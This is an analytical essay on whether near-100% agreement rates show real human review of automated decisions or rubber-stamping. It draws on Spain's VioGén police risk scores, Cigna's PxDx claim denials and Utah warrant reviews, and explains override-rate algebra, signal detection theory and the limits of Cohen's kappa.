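# What a high agreement rate shows about human review of automated decisions

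## What an agreement rate records and what rubber-stamping means

Many organisations let software propose a decision and require a person to approve it before it takes effect. This reviewer may be a police officer checking a risk score, a caseworker checking a fraud flag or a moderator checking a post that a classifier has marked for removal. The simplest record of this work is the agreement rate, the share of the software's proposals that reviewers leave unchanged. When the rate is close to 100%, critics tend to call the review a rubber stamp. The organisation can answer that the software is accurate and that reviewers have little to correct. Spain has had this argument over VioGén, the system its police use to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again.

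### Where VioGén's 95% comes from

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007. When a woman reports violence, an officer interviews her, consults other sources such as witnesses and police databases, and fills in a form about the man, the woman and the violence between them. The software adds up the answers, with a fixed weight for each question, and converts the total into a risk level. Until 2025 there were five levels: negligible (*no apreciado*), low, medium, high and extreme. The level determines how much protection the police provide, from an occasional check to a round-the-clock guard.

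The officer can also influence the result after the calculation. González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas (2018) describe this last step in *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book that the ministry published. The software shows a summary of the answers and asks whether the officer agrees with the automatic result. An officer who disagrees can enter another risk level and give reasons. Agreement, they write, is usually very high, "del orden del 95%" (on the order of 95%).

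They cite Jorge Zurita Bayona for that number. He wrote a 2014 doctoral thesis on risk prediction and is also listed among the book's collaborators. Most later mentions lead back to him. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) credits "a 2014 study", and Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites him by name. In 2024 The New York Times attributed the same percentage to officials. Its follow-up article, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), presented the percentage as the newspaper's own finding. Neither article gives a sample or a period, so it is unclear whether officials had made a newer count or were repeating the old one.

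The 2014 agreement rate describes how officers responded to an earlier set of scores. The ministry tested new forms in 2015 and 2016, replaced them again in March 2019 and moved to a new platform in 2025. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped to create the system, told AlgorithmWatch that the 2019 change alone almost doubled the number of high-risk cases.

An agreement rate also counts assessments rather than people. One passage in the Eticas audit says that 95% of police officers leave the score unchanged, while the rest of the document applies the figure to cases. These claims differ, because a rate of 95% over cases could come from a force in which every officer changes one score in twenty, or from one in which a few officers change scores often and the others never do.

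### Two readings of the same number

Eticas, which audits algorithms, offered the ministry an internal audit of VioGén. The ministry did not take up the offer, and Eticas then examined the system from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, a group that works with survivors of domestic violence. Eticas concluded from the 95% that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and are "delegating their agency" to the system. It goes further in its web summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, where it says that because protection depends on the score, the decision is "being left to an algorithm".

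The ministry could argue that officers seldom overrule the system because its estimates seldom need correcting. It could cite González Álvarez and colleagues, who insist that the estimate does not come from a machine alone, since the officers who investigated a case know it best and can correct the result. According to The New York Times, police are also trained to overrule the system when the evidence calls for it.

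That argument holds only if the scores are nearly always right, and the published measures of accuracy do not establish this. AlgorithmWatch reports a 2017 study by López Ossorio and his team that put VioGén's "area under the curve" between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen case with later violence higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Random scoring would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking would get 1. VioGén therefore ranks cases a good deal better than chance, but this measure does not show how many women received the wrong risk level or whether an officer with the same file would have done any better. An officer who could not do better has no good reason to overrule the system.

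### What an officer could change

Both readings assume that an officer who disagreed could have recorded the disagreement. This was only partly true. Eticas writes that officers could raise the score but never lower it. Under the current protocol, the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), officers may likewise raise the result at the first assessment and at each reassessment if signs that the form does not capture make this necessary for the woman's protection.

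The evidence for earlier years conflicts. According to the ministry's 2018 book, the officer assigns whatever level he considers most appropriate, and the book doesn't mention whether he may only raise the score. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case decided by Spain's Audiencia Nacional in September 2020. The algorithm had returned a low risk, and the officers, without further inquiries, entered the lower level "no apreciado". The court held the ministry liable for protecting the woman poorly. So officers lowered a score at least once, and when Zurita Bayona obtained his figure, the upward-only rule may not have applied, or officers may not have followed it in practice.

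Under an upward-only rule, an officer who thinks a score is too high must leave it in place, and the log counts the case as agreement. Overrides can therefore show only that the system underestimated a danger. But the rule alone does not explain an agreement rate as high as 95%. According to figures that Eticas reproduces, about 87% of active cases were at the two lowest levels at the end of 2021, so officers had plenty of room to raise scores.

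A second gap arises because the officer who reviews the output also supplies the input. The 2025 protocol lets officers complete the initial form as many times as necessary before the file goes to the court, within 72 hours, and only the last version counts. An officer who distrusts a result could reconsider a doubtful answer and then agree with the new level. A count of final agreements would miss that correction.

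The overhaul took effect on 30 June 2025. Officials described it to The New York Times as a long-planned update, not a response to criticism. The Ministerio del Interior abolished the negligible risk level, leaving four levels, and now divides low-risk cases by whether a court has protective measures in force. Police must enter more information about the victim. The ministry also states more explicitly than before that the officer supervises and makes the final decision, "ya sea en acuerdo o desacuerdo" (whether in agreement or disagreement).

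These words assign responsibility, but they do not change how an approval appears in the log. The loss of a level affects the count because an officer who would once have raised a case from negligible to low now finds it already at low and has nothing to change. The agreement rate could therefore rise without any change in how officers work, so figures from before and after June 2025 are not comparable.

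### The basic terms

VioGén's score is one kind of automated output. The same vocabulary serves for any system that puts a proposal before a reviewer.

| Term | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Automated output | | The score, classification, recommendation or proposed action that a system puts before a reviewer |
| Agreement rate | A | The share of automated outputs that the reviewer leaves unchanged |
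| Override rate | O | The share of automated outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects; O = 1 − A |
| Error rate | e | The share of automated outputs that are wrong by the standard the review should apply |
| Catch rate | c | The share of wrong outputs that the reviewer changes |
| False override rate | f | The share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes |

The 2014 figure puts A at about 0.95 and O at about 0.05. It does not determine e, c or f individually, although A is their product.

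The error rate is harder to determine than the table suggests, because someone has to know which outputs were wrong. That requires ground truth, which is the correct answer for a case, established independently of the system and of the reviewer under test. For a forecast of violence, later events provide it only in part. The New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after an assessment and found that 55 of them had scores of negligible or low. The ministry objected that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. It also gave the newspaper a broader figure, that about 14% of the women at low risk had reported new harm. Those cases are not all errors either, since some women at low risk will suffer new violence even if every score is sound.

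The opposite mistake, a score that is too high, is even harder to detect. As González Álvarez and colleagues acknowledge, a high score triggers protection meant to prevent the attack it predicts. If no attack follows, the score may have been too high or the protection may have worked. A usable standard for review would therefore be based on which level the evidence available at the time supported, and not only on what happened afterwards.

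Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Psychologists divide the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Since 2019, VioGén has attached a special warning to cases it classes as potentially lethal. An officer who fails to act on a credible death threat because no warning appeared would be making this error. In an error of commission, a person does what the system proposes despite contrary information, as when an officer confirms a low score even though a statement on the desk plainly supports a higher one.

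That definition covers only evidence that was available to the reviewer. Lobna Hemid reported her husband to police near Madrid in January 2022. The software rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later he killed her. The New York Times reported that police had recorded that she was tired during questioning and wanted to go home, and that neighbours said nobody had interviewed them. If the officer had evidence of a greater danger and deferred to the score, automation bias is a fair description. If the evidence never reached the file, the fault lies in the inquiry, and an unbiased reviewer might have confirmed the same score.

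### Three questions about one approval

Rubber-stamping means approving outputs that the reviewer would have approved even if they were wrong. A log of approvals records only what the reviewer did with the outputs she received, not what she would have done with different ones. Automation bias can cause rubber-stamping, but so can a lack of time to open the file or a lack of authority to reject an output that the file contradicts. If regulations bar an officer from lowering scores, she will rubber-stamp those that are too high, however closely she reads the file.

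Three different questions tend to run together when people argue about an approval:

- Would the reviewer have changed this output had it been wrong?
- What would the reviewer have decided without seeing the output?
- What would have happened with no reviewer at all?

The answers can differ within a single case. Suppose that the system returns a low risk, and that low is the right level on the evidence. The officer reads the woman's statement, checks the man's record, finds nothing that the form left out and confirms the score. Her review was real, because she would have raised the level if the statement had revealed a danger that the form does not cover. The score also changed her decision, because without it she would have written "medium", as she habitually goes one step up when there are small children in the home. But her approval did not affect the result, because the level would also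 have been low with no reviewer.

A colleague at the same desk confirms the score without opening the file, as he would have done whatever was in it. If asked for his own estimate, he would also have said "low", which is what he says about nearly everyone. The log records both his decision and hers as agreements, but he is the one rubber-stamping, even though his unaided opinion matches the output and hers does not.

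Much of the dispute over VioGén comes from people answering different questions on this list. Eticas concludes that an algorithm is making the decision, and the 95% supports this in one sense, because in those cases the final level is the same as it would have been if nobody had been asked to confirm it, although somebody would still have had to fill in the form. The defence that officers are trained to overrule the score is about what they would do when it is wrong, which the 95% doesn't measure. Another question is how seeing the score first affects officers' decisions. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, told The New York Times that it would be better for people to state their decision before they see the system's. A police force that did this would learn how often its officers' own judgement differs from the score, but not yet whether they catch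 the score's mistakes.

The question about wrong outputs has a counterpart in philosophy, where Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) what it takes for people to remain in control of a machine that acts partly on its own. One of their conditions, "tracking", is that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the relevant facts of the situation. Having a person press a button at the end of the process does not meet this condition unless different reasons would have led to a different decision. For VioGén, a credible threat to a woman's life is such a reason, and the test is whether its presence would change the level she receives.

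Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition to the whole arrangement of people, software and institutions, not just to the reviewer. If the form already captures the threat and the software raises the level, the arrangement has responded to the reason even though the officer only clicked to confirm. The condition therefore requires that some part of the arrangement would respond, but not that every reviewer catch every kind of error. Where an organisation names the reviewer as the safeguard against the software's mistakes, the reviewer must be the one who responds.

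Finding out whether a reviewer is rubber-stamping requires counterfactual evidence, meaning evidence of what the reviewer would have decided if the output had been different, wrong or absent. The most direct way to get it is to plant an error, by giving the reviewer an output known to be wrong and seeing whether they catch it. Most rules and audits use procedural or outcome criteria instead. Procedural criteria concern the conditions of review, such as whether the reviewer has the time, information, competence and authority to disagree. Outcome criteria concern its results, such as how many decisions the review changed and whether the changes were right. The agreement rate is an outcome criterion that covers only how many decisions changed.

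## Why one agreement rate fits both careful and careless review

A reviewer can change an output that was wrong or one that was correct, and both changes lower the agreement rate by the same amount. Suppose a benefits office uses software to propose whether to grant or refuse each claim, and a caseworker confirms or reverses every proposal. She reverses 200 out of 10,000, so her agreement rate is 98%. She may have corrected 200 mistakes, made 200 of her own, or done some of each. The rate also does not show how many mistakes the software made.

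### What makes up the override rate

A share e of the proposals are wrong and the caseworker changes a share c of those, which contributes e × c. The remaining 1 − e are correct and she changes a share f of them, which adds (1 − e) × f. Together the two terms give the override rate:

O = e·c + (1 − e)·f

If 10% of the proposals are wrong, and a reviewer overturns 70% of those and 1% of the correct ones, she rightly overturns 7% of all proposals and wrongly overturns 0.9%. The office sees an override rate of 7.9% and an agreement rate of 92.1%. It cannot work out the three original rates from its log, because the log gives only one number and there are three unknowns.

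Epidemiologists use the same equation to correct disease surveys for imperfect tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a study in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An infected person corresponds to a wrong output, and a positive test to an override. A separate validation study, which compared a rapid test with a laboratory standard, found values of 94.1% for the equivalent of c and 3.1% for the equivalent of f. With those values, the equation gives an estimated infection rate of 2.4%, less than half the share who tested positive.

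The correction was possible because someone had already measured how the test performs on people with and without the disease. An ordinary review log doesn't include such measurements of the caseworker.

Edwards and colleagues also point out that the equation fails when a test comes back positive equally often for infected and uninfected people, because the share of positive results then carries no information about how many people are infected. The same problem arises when c equals f, meaning a reviewer is as likely to override a correct output as a wrong one, which is rubber-stamping. Someone who approves everything has c = f = 0. Someone who reverses an occasional proposal at random, perhaps to avoid looking idle, is also rubber-stamping, and her override rate would stay the same if the software became much worse.

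### Three ways to reach 98%

The table shows three versions of the benefits office, each with 10,000 proposals. Every claim has only two possible results, so a reviewer who reverses a proposal either corrects an error or introduces one.

| | Accurate software, careful reviewer | Accurate software, random reversals | Poor software, lax reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 2% | 2% | 20% |
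| Catch rate (c) | 100% | 2% | 10% |
| False override rate (f) | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Wrong proposals | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Wrong proposals reversed | 200 | 4 | 200 |
| Correct proposals reversed | 0 | 196 | 0 |
| Agreement rate | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 392 | 1,800 |

When operators defend a high agreement rate, they have the careful reviewer in mind. A caseworker who reverses decisions at random misses 196 errors and adds 196 new ones, so the office would do better with no review at all. The lax reviewer does some good, since all her reversals are correct, but 1,800 people still receive the wrong decision.

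If the office had an expert check the 200 reversals, it would identify the random reviewer, because 196 of her reversals would be unjustified. The same check would not separate the careful reviewer from the lax one, because all their reversals were right. They differ in the 9,800 proposals each approved, where none of the careful reviewer's approvals is wrong but about 18% of the lax reviewer's are.

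Two of these examples set f at zero to keep the sums simple, but real reviewers do overturn correct outputs. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. In the first ten recordings, the advice was right 90% of the time, but the participants were right only about 81% of the time. They would have scored 90% by accepting everything, so they must have rejected some correct advice. The equation puts f between about 10%, if they caught none of the system's errors, and about 21%, if they caught all of them.

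The catch rate is also not entirely fixed, because it averages over different kinds of error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. The fair mark was 8 in some versions and 2 in others, and teachers could work it out from a list of which answers were correct. Some teachers were told that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI system had. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from AI gave marks 22% further from the fair mark than those who believed it came from a colleague. When the 5 was too generous, the researchers found no clear difference between the two groups.

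A caseworker's catch rate can therefore fall because a software update has replaced errors she tends to notice with errors she tends to accept. VioGén's rule that scores can only be raised is an extreme case, because it keeps the catch rate at zero for scores that are too high.

### When someone knows the error rate

The agreement rate becomes much more informative if the office has an independent measure of e. Corrected errors are only a part of all overrides, so e·c cannot be larger than O. Dividing by e gives a ceiling on the catch rate:

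c ≤ O/e

Suppose caseworkers reverse 5% of proposals. A separate team decides a random sample of the same claims afresh and finds that 20% of the proposals were wrong. For every 10,000 proposals, that means 500 reversals and 2,000 errors. Even if every reversal corrected an error, the caseworkers caught only a quarter of the errors and missed 1,500. If they instead overturned 2% of the 8,000 correct proposals, 160 of the reversals were mistakes, and they caught only 340 errors, or 17%.

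This is the only situation in which critics can use a high agreement rate to prove that review fails to stop most errors. For VioGén, they would need independent evidence that the error rate is well above the override rate of about 5%.

The separate team must judge the proposals as they stood before review, and it must check a large enough sample. If it checks 200 claims and finds 40 wrong proposals, the true error rate probably lies between 15% and 26%, which puts the ceiling on the share of errors reviewers catch somewhere between 19% and 33%. The conclusion that most errors pass review holds across that range, but it might not hold if the measured error rate were 7%.

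Reviewers' impressions of the software are a poor substitute for such a sample. Schlicker and colleagues made their system steadily worse, from 90% correct in the first ten recordings to 0% in the last ten. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants said without being asked that it had become less reliable.

An operator cannot use the same argument to prove that review is good. When 2% of proposals are wrong and caseworkers reverse 2%, the catch rate c could be anything from 0% to 100%. The best available lower bound relies on O being a weighted average of c and f. If the reviewer does no worse than chance, c is at least as large as f, and therefore at least as large as O. Edwards and colleagues give the medical version: if 30% of people test positive and the test wrongly flags fewer than 30% of the healthy, it must detect at least 30% of the sick. That would be informative about a test,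 but at 98% agreement the same reasoning guarantees a catch rate of only 2%.

High agreement does tightly limit f, which cannot exceed O/(1 − e). With e and O both at 2%, the caseworkers overturn at most about 2% of the correct proposals. An operator may fairly claim that its reviewers rarely overturn correct proposals, although the same is true of reviewers who approve everything.

### How much one approval counts as evidence

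Even if it proves nothing, each approval might shift an observer's opinion of the caseworker a little. To see by how much, suppose she is either attentive and catches 80% of errors, or inattentive and catches 5%. She never overturns correct proposals, and 1% of all proposals are wrong.

If 1% of routine proposals are wrong, an attentive caseworker who notices 80% of the errors and rejects only those approves a given proposal with probability 1 − 0.01 × 0.80, or 99.2%. For an inattentive caseworker who notices 5% of the errors, the probability is 1 − 0.01 × 0.05, or 99.95%. One approval therefore favours inattention by a likelihood ratio of about 1.008 (99.95 / 99.2). An observer who began with even odds would, after seeing one approval, put the probability that the caseworker is inattentive at 50.2%.

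Now suppose that she approves a planted error. An inattentive caseworker does this 95% of the time and an attentive one 20% of the time, a ratio of 4.75. The same observer, starting from even odds, would now put the probability that she is inattentive at 83%. About 207 routine approvals in a row would have the same effect.

An observer learns little from most routine approvals because careful and careless caseworkers both approve correct proposals, and nearly all proposals are correct. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use a similar idea in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, where they define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from what the person would have recommended unaided. They argue that reliance cannot be defined when the two recommendations match. An approval log includes both situations without distinguishing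 them.

Weak evidence can still add up over many decisions. In 10,000 proposals with an error rate of 1%, an attentive caseworker should reverse about 80 and an inattentive one about five. A log with five reversals is therefore overwhelming evidence of inattention.

But this calculation depends on knowing that the error rate is 1%. If the software is wrong only once in 1,600 proposals, an attentive caseworker will also make about five reversals in 10,000. When f is zero, the number of reversals depends only on the product of e and c, so a low error rate with a high catch rate can produce the same log as a higher error rate with a low catch rate. With a log of ten million proposals, we could estimate that product very precisely, but we still couldn't separate the two rates. A planted error avoids the problem because the office already knows that the output is wrong.

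A routine reversal can be stronger evidence than a routine approval, depending on f, the rate at which caseworkers overturn correct proposals. If neither caseworker ever overturns a correct proposal, the attentive one is 16 times as likely as the inattentive one to reverse a given proposal. If both overturn 1% of correct proposals, the ratio drops to about 1.7, because most of either caseworker's reversals are then mistakes.

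### Telling errors apart and being willing to object

Two reviewers may reverse the same number of proposals but choose very different ones. Guo and colleagues compare a person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but picks the best occasions to do so. The gap between their results is what the person loses by failing to tell good recommendations from bad. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that how closely people align with an AI system in experiments does not show when they were right or how the advice influenced them. Their review excluded studies that measured only agreement or similar quantities, and 22 of 729 search results met all its criteria.

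Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to separate the two things that shape a reviewer's overrides, sensitivity and response bias. Psychologists use the theory to study judgments made from uncertain evidence, such as whether a person heard a faint tone. In oversight, the signal is an error in the output. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can detect errors, and response bias is her tendency to report one, given the evidence she perceives.

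In the standard model, each output gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Correct outputs produce a range of impressions that follows a bell curve. Wrong outputs produce a curve of the same shape, shifted towards greater suspicion. She objects whenever an impression passes her threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which follows from her catch rate and false override rate:

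d′ = z(c) − z(f)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and overturns 5% of correct outputs has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. If the two curves coincide, d′ is zero and she cannot tell errors from correct outputs, so she objects to both equally often and c = f.

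Her threshold can move while d′ stays the same. If she becomes less willing to object, both c and f fall and the agreement rate rises, although she is no worse at recognising errors. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the general rule that the best threshold depends on how common signals are, on sensitivity, and on the costs and benefits of each result. When errors are rare, a reviewer needs stronger grounds to object, because most outputs that look slightly suspicious are correct.

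The next table applies this to 10,000 proposals with an error rate of 1%, of which 100 are therefore wrong.

| Reviewer | d′ | c | f | Agreement rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats a missed error as 99 times worse than a false override | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | 88.5% | 1,069 |
| The reviewer from the example above | 2.5 | 80% | 5% | 94.3% | 515 |
| Aims for the fewest wrong decisions in total | 2.5 | 27% | 0.1% | 99.6% | 83 |
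| Objects at random | 0 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 136 |

The agreement rate of a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 can range from 88.5% to 99.6%, depending on what she is trying to achieve. At 99.6%, her rate is the same as that of a person who cannot recognise errors at all.

The reviewer with the fewest wrong decisions catches only 27% of the errors, and she would be right to defend her record if missed errors and false overrides did equal harm. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a related result with a model of people who take advice from AI. When the AI is more accurate than the person, a general tendency to accept its advice improves performance. A tendency to approve is therefore not negligent in itself. But if the office employs caseworkers because a wrongful refusal can leave a family without income, it has already decided that some missed errors matter more than false overrides. A catch rate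 of 27% would be hard to reconcile with that purpose.

Thresholds can also shift without a noticeable change in overall accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people look at sets of 16 words and judge whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, some saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and others explored the evidence with AI support but no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but those who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present than those who had no help. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the unaided group in how much evidence it needed. Participants were looking for a theme, not an AI error, so the result does not show how many errors a reviewer would miss.

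The calculation depends on what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and they note that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. If a caseworker reverses a refusal that is accurate under the office's rules but unfair to a disabled applicant, the reversal raises f if only inaccurate outputs count as errors, and c if unfair ones count too.

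A routine log seldom contains the quantities an organisation needs to apply signal detection theory. Both c and f require ground truth, and when a reviewer makes very few false overrides, there is too little data to estimate f. If she makes none, z(f) is minus infinity and d′ has no usable value. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe this problem in research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events. Many of the usual tasks produce so few false alarms that researchers cannot reliably tell whether people have become less sensitive or less willing to respond.

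### Why Cohen's kappa does not help

A common remedy for misleading agreement rates is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call it the most used agreement statistic in the literature. Its formula is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement to expect if two raters made their classifications independently, each using every category as often as before. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

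Suppose the office's software now flags 100 of 10,000 claims for suspected fraud. The caseworker also flags 100, but only one of them is on the software's list. The two agree about that claim and about the 9,801 that neither flagged, so the agreement rate is 98.02%. If each had flagged 1% of claims at random, they would on average both have flagged 0.01% of claims and both have cleared 98.01%. That gives the same 98.02% agreement rate, so kappa is zero.

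If the caseworker had copied the software's list, kappa would have been 1, its highest possible value, so kappa cannot be used to test for rubber-stamping.

A kappa of zero is no easier to interpret. The 100 claims the caseworker picked may be the real frauds, which would mean she rejected 99 false accusations and found 99 frauds that the software missed. Or she may have picked them at random. Kappa is the same either way because it measures only how well her decisions match the software's, not whether they are correct.

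Another well-known weakness of kappa is that it can be low despite high agreement when one category is much more common than the rest. Zec and colleagues had three people classify 57 clinical trials, almost all of which had assigned individuals rather than whole communities to treatments. The evaluators' agreement on this feature was 84%, but kappa was only 0.04. Zec and colleagues recommend using Gwet's AC1 instead, which was 0.88.

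In the fraud example, AC1 adds almost nothing to the raw agreement rate. It is 0.98 when the caseworker and the software share a single flag and 1 when she copies every flag. Statistics like AC1 are better suited to people who judge the same material separately. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) used AC1 this way for 40 data analyses, each assessed by three independent reviewers with advanced statistical training. The average AC1 between reviewers was 0.30, a sign that they often disagreed about which analyses had serious flaws. A caseworker who sees the software's answer before giving her own is not an independent rater. She could agree with it because the evidence led her to the same answer or because she deferred to the software.

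### How few errors routine work contains

The remaining option is to establish the truth for every claim in the log and count the errors that the caseworker caught. Even then, there are often too few errors to estimate her catch rate precisely. If 1% of proposals are wrong, 1,000 claims will contain about ten errors, though there could easily be four or 17 by chance. If there are ten and she caught five, her estimated catch rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19% to 81%, so she could be catching anywhere from about one error in five to four in five.

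To narrow that interval to about ten percentage points on either side, the office would need around 96 errors, and therefore about 9,600 claims with established answers. A smaller audit of approvals takes less work but can be falsely reassuring. If the caseworker reversed only the five errors she caught, the five she missed are among 995 approvals. A random check of 100 approvals would miss all five 59% of the time.

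*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI systems that review software code, shows how little perfect agreement in a small sample proves. A second AI model rechecked 40 verdicts and agreed with every one. The 95% upper limit on the rate of disagreement was about 7%, far too high to support an error rate of around 0.5%. To support that rate, the researchers would have needed about 600 verdicts with no disagreements. No human rechecked the verdicts, and the researchers acknowledge that two models may make the same mistakes.

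The same difficulty affects the measurement of f. In the HIV example, the standard error of the estimated infection rate was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the 2.4% estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty arose because the validation study included only 32 people without the disease.

A caseworker who handles 1,000 claims a year would need almost ten years to reach 9,600, and the software would probably change several times before then. The office could reach that number in one year by pooling the claims of ten caseworkers, but it would learn only their average catch rate. An average of 50% could come from ten people who each catch half of the errors, or from five who catch nearly all and five who approve everything.

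## What time, information and authority can show

An office can check whether its reviewers had what they needed, such as time, information and authority, without waiting for errors to accumulate. If any of these conditions was missing, the review was not real, but meeting them all shows only that a real review was possible. For example, a caseworker who had no time to read a file cannot have found a mistake that only the file reveals, but one who had an hour may not have spent it reviewing the file.

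A lack of time, information or authority prevents a reviewer from correcting some kinds of error, but not all. For example, a reviewer who sees only a one-line summary can still reject a proposal to pay a retirement pension to a six-year-old, but she can't notice that a medical report in the file contradicts the summary.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, handled this duty with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it covers each one. Software flags claims that do not match the list. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening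 the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 refusals took ten seconds.

Internal Cigna documents showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total for all the doctors. The documents also gave totals for each doctor, so the evidence that reviews were short does not depend on how Cigna measured the time. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February. If she had worked only on these claims for eight hours every weekday, she would have had just under ten seconds for each.

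Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to answer further questions. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the system's development, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended PxDx as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

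If Cigna's doctors signed refusals without opening the files, they were rubber-stamping, because they would have signed whatever the files contained. This would be true even if every refusal was correct, so it can be established without knowing the error rate. Muney may be right that most of the flagged claims fell outside Cigna's policy, but that defends the accuracy of the refusals, not the way the doctors reviewed them.

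After the investigation, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of Congress, wrote to Cigna about PxDx. According to ProPublica, she noted that about 80% of certain refusals to authorise treatment in advance were overturned on appeal, but suggested only that this figure might be a guide to Cigna's commercial business. Some accounts give PxDx a reversal rate of 90%, but that number does not appear in the original investigation.

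### When three minutes is enough

Most review is slower than this, and it is harder to say how fast is too fast. The largest body of timing data comes from Utah, where police officers request search warrants from judges through an electronic system. The requests come from people rather than software, but the judge can approve or reject them, as a reviewer of automated decisions can. The officer swears to the facts in an affidavit, and the judge decides whether they establish "probable cause", a reasonable basis for believing that a search will turn up evidence of a crime.

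De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed 33,465 warrant applications that nearly 120 judges reviewed between March 2017 and January 2020. Judges approved over 93% on the first submission and over 98% eventually. The median review lasted three minutes and three seconds, and about one in ten took a minute or less. The system times each review from when the judge opens the affidavit until the decision, so the recorded time is the most the judge can have spent reading.

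The median approved affidavit had 979 words. An average adult, reading English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, would need just over four minutes to read it, but the median approval took 2 minutes 50 seconds. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

That conclusion is plausible for whole documents but weaker for the facts, which are the part that matters. About half of a typical affidavit is standard wording, the officer's qualifications and similar material. The facts had a median length of 465 words, which the same average reader could finish in under two minutes. The typical review was therefore long enough to read the typical facts, but left less than a minute to weigh them and issue the warrant.

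Individual cases can be much clearer. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking. The affidavit contained nearly 2,700 words of dense factual argument, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it in that time. Another judge spent 39 seconds on an incorrectly completed request. The resulting warrant named no owner or address and authorised police to seize "a rose gold iPhone". The error was probably harmless, but a judge who had read the warrant would have seen it.

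Court officials gave The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) innocent explanations for quick approvals. A judge may already have read and rejected an earlier version, or an officer may have sent several affidavits that share the same facts. De Figueiredo and colleagues tested both. Excluding resubmissions raised the median approval time by three seconds, while excluding affidavits that closely resembled others lowered it by about twelve seconds. Excluding drink-driving cases, which follow a standard form, raised the median by only 21 seconds. These explanations therefore do not account for the general speed, although any of them could account for a particular fast approval.

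Speed can also reflect expertise. An experienced judge can go straight to the passage where an affidavit is likely to be weak, and an experienced officer knows what judges will accept. Some judgments need almost no time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex, and it counts this as a real decision.

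In Utah, judges who were former prosecutors took about two minutes longer than the others to review warrant applications and were less likely to approve them. This does not fit the idea that judges are quick because they are familiar with warrants, although De Figueiredo and colleagues warn against reading cause into such correlations. They also acknowledge that they have "no true baseline", since nobody knows how long a review should take or how many of the applications deserved approval. They do not accuse the judges of pure rubber-stamping, partly because some judges approved nearly everything while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%.

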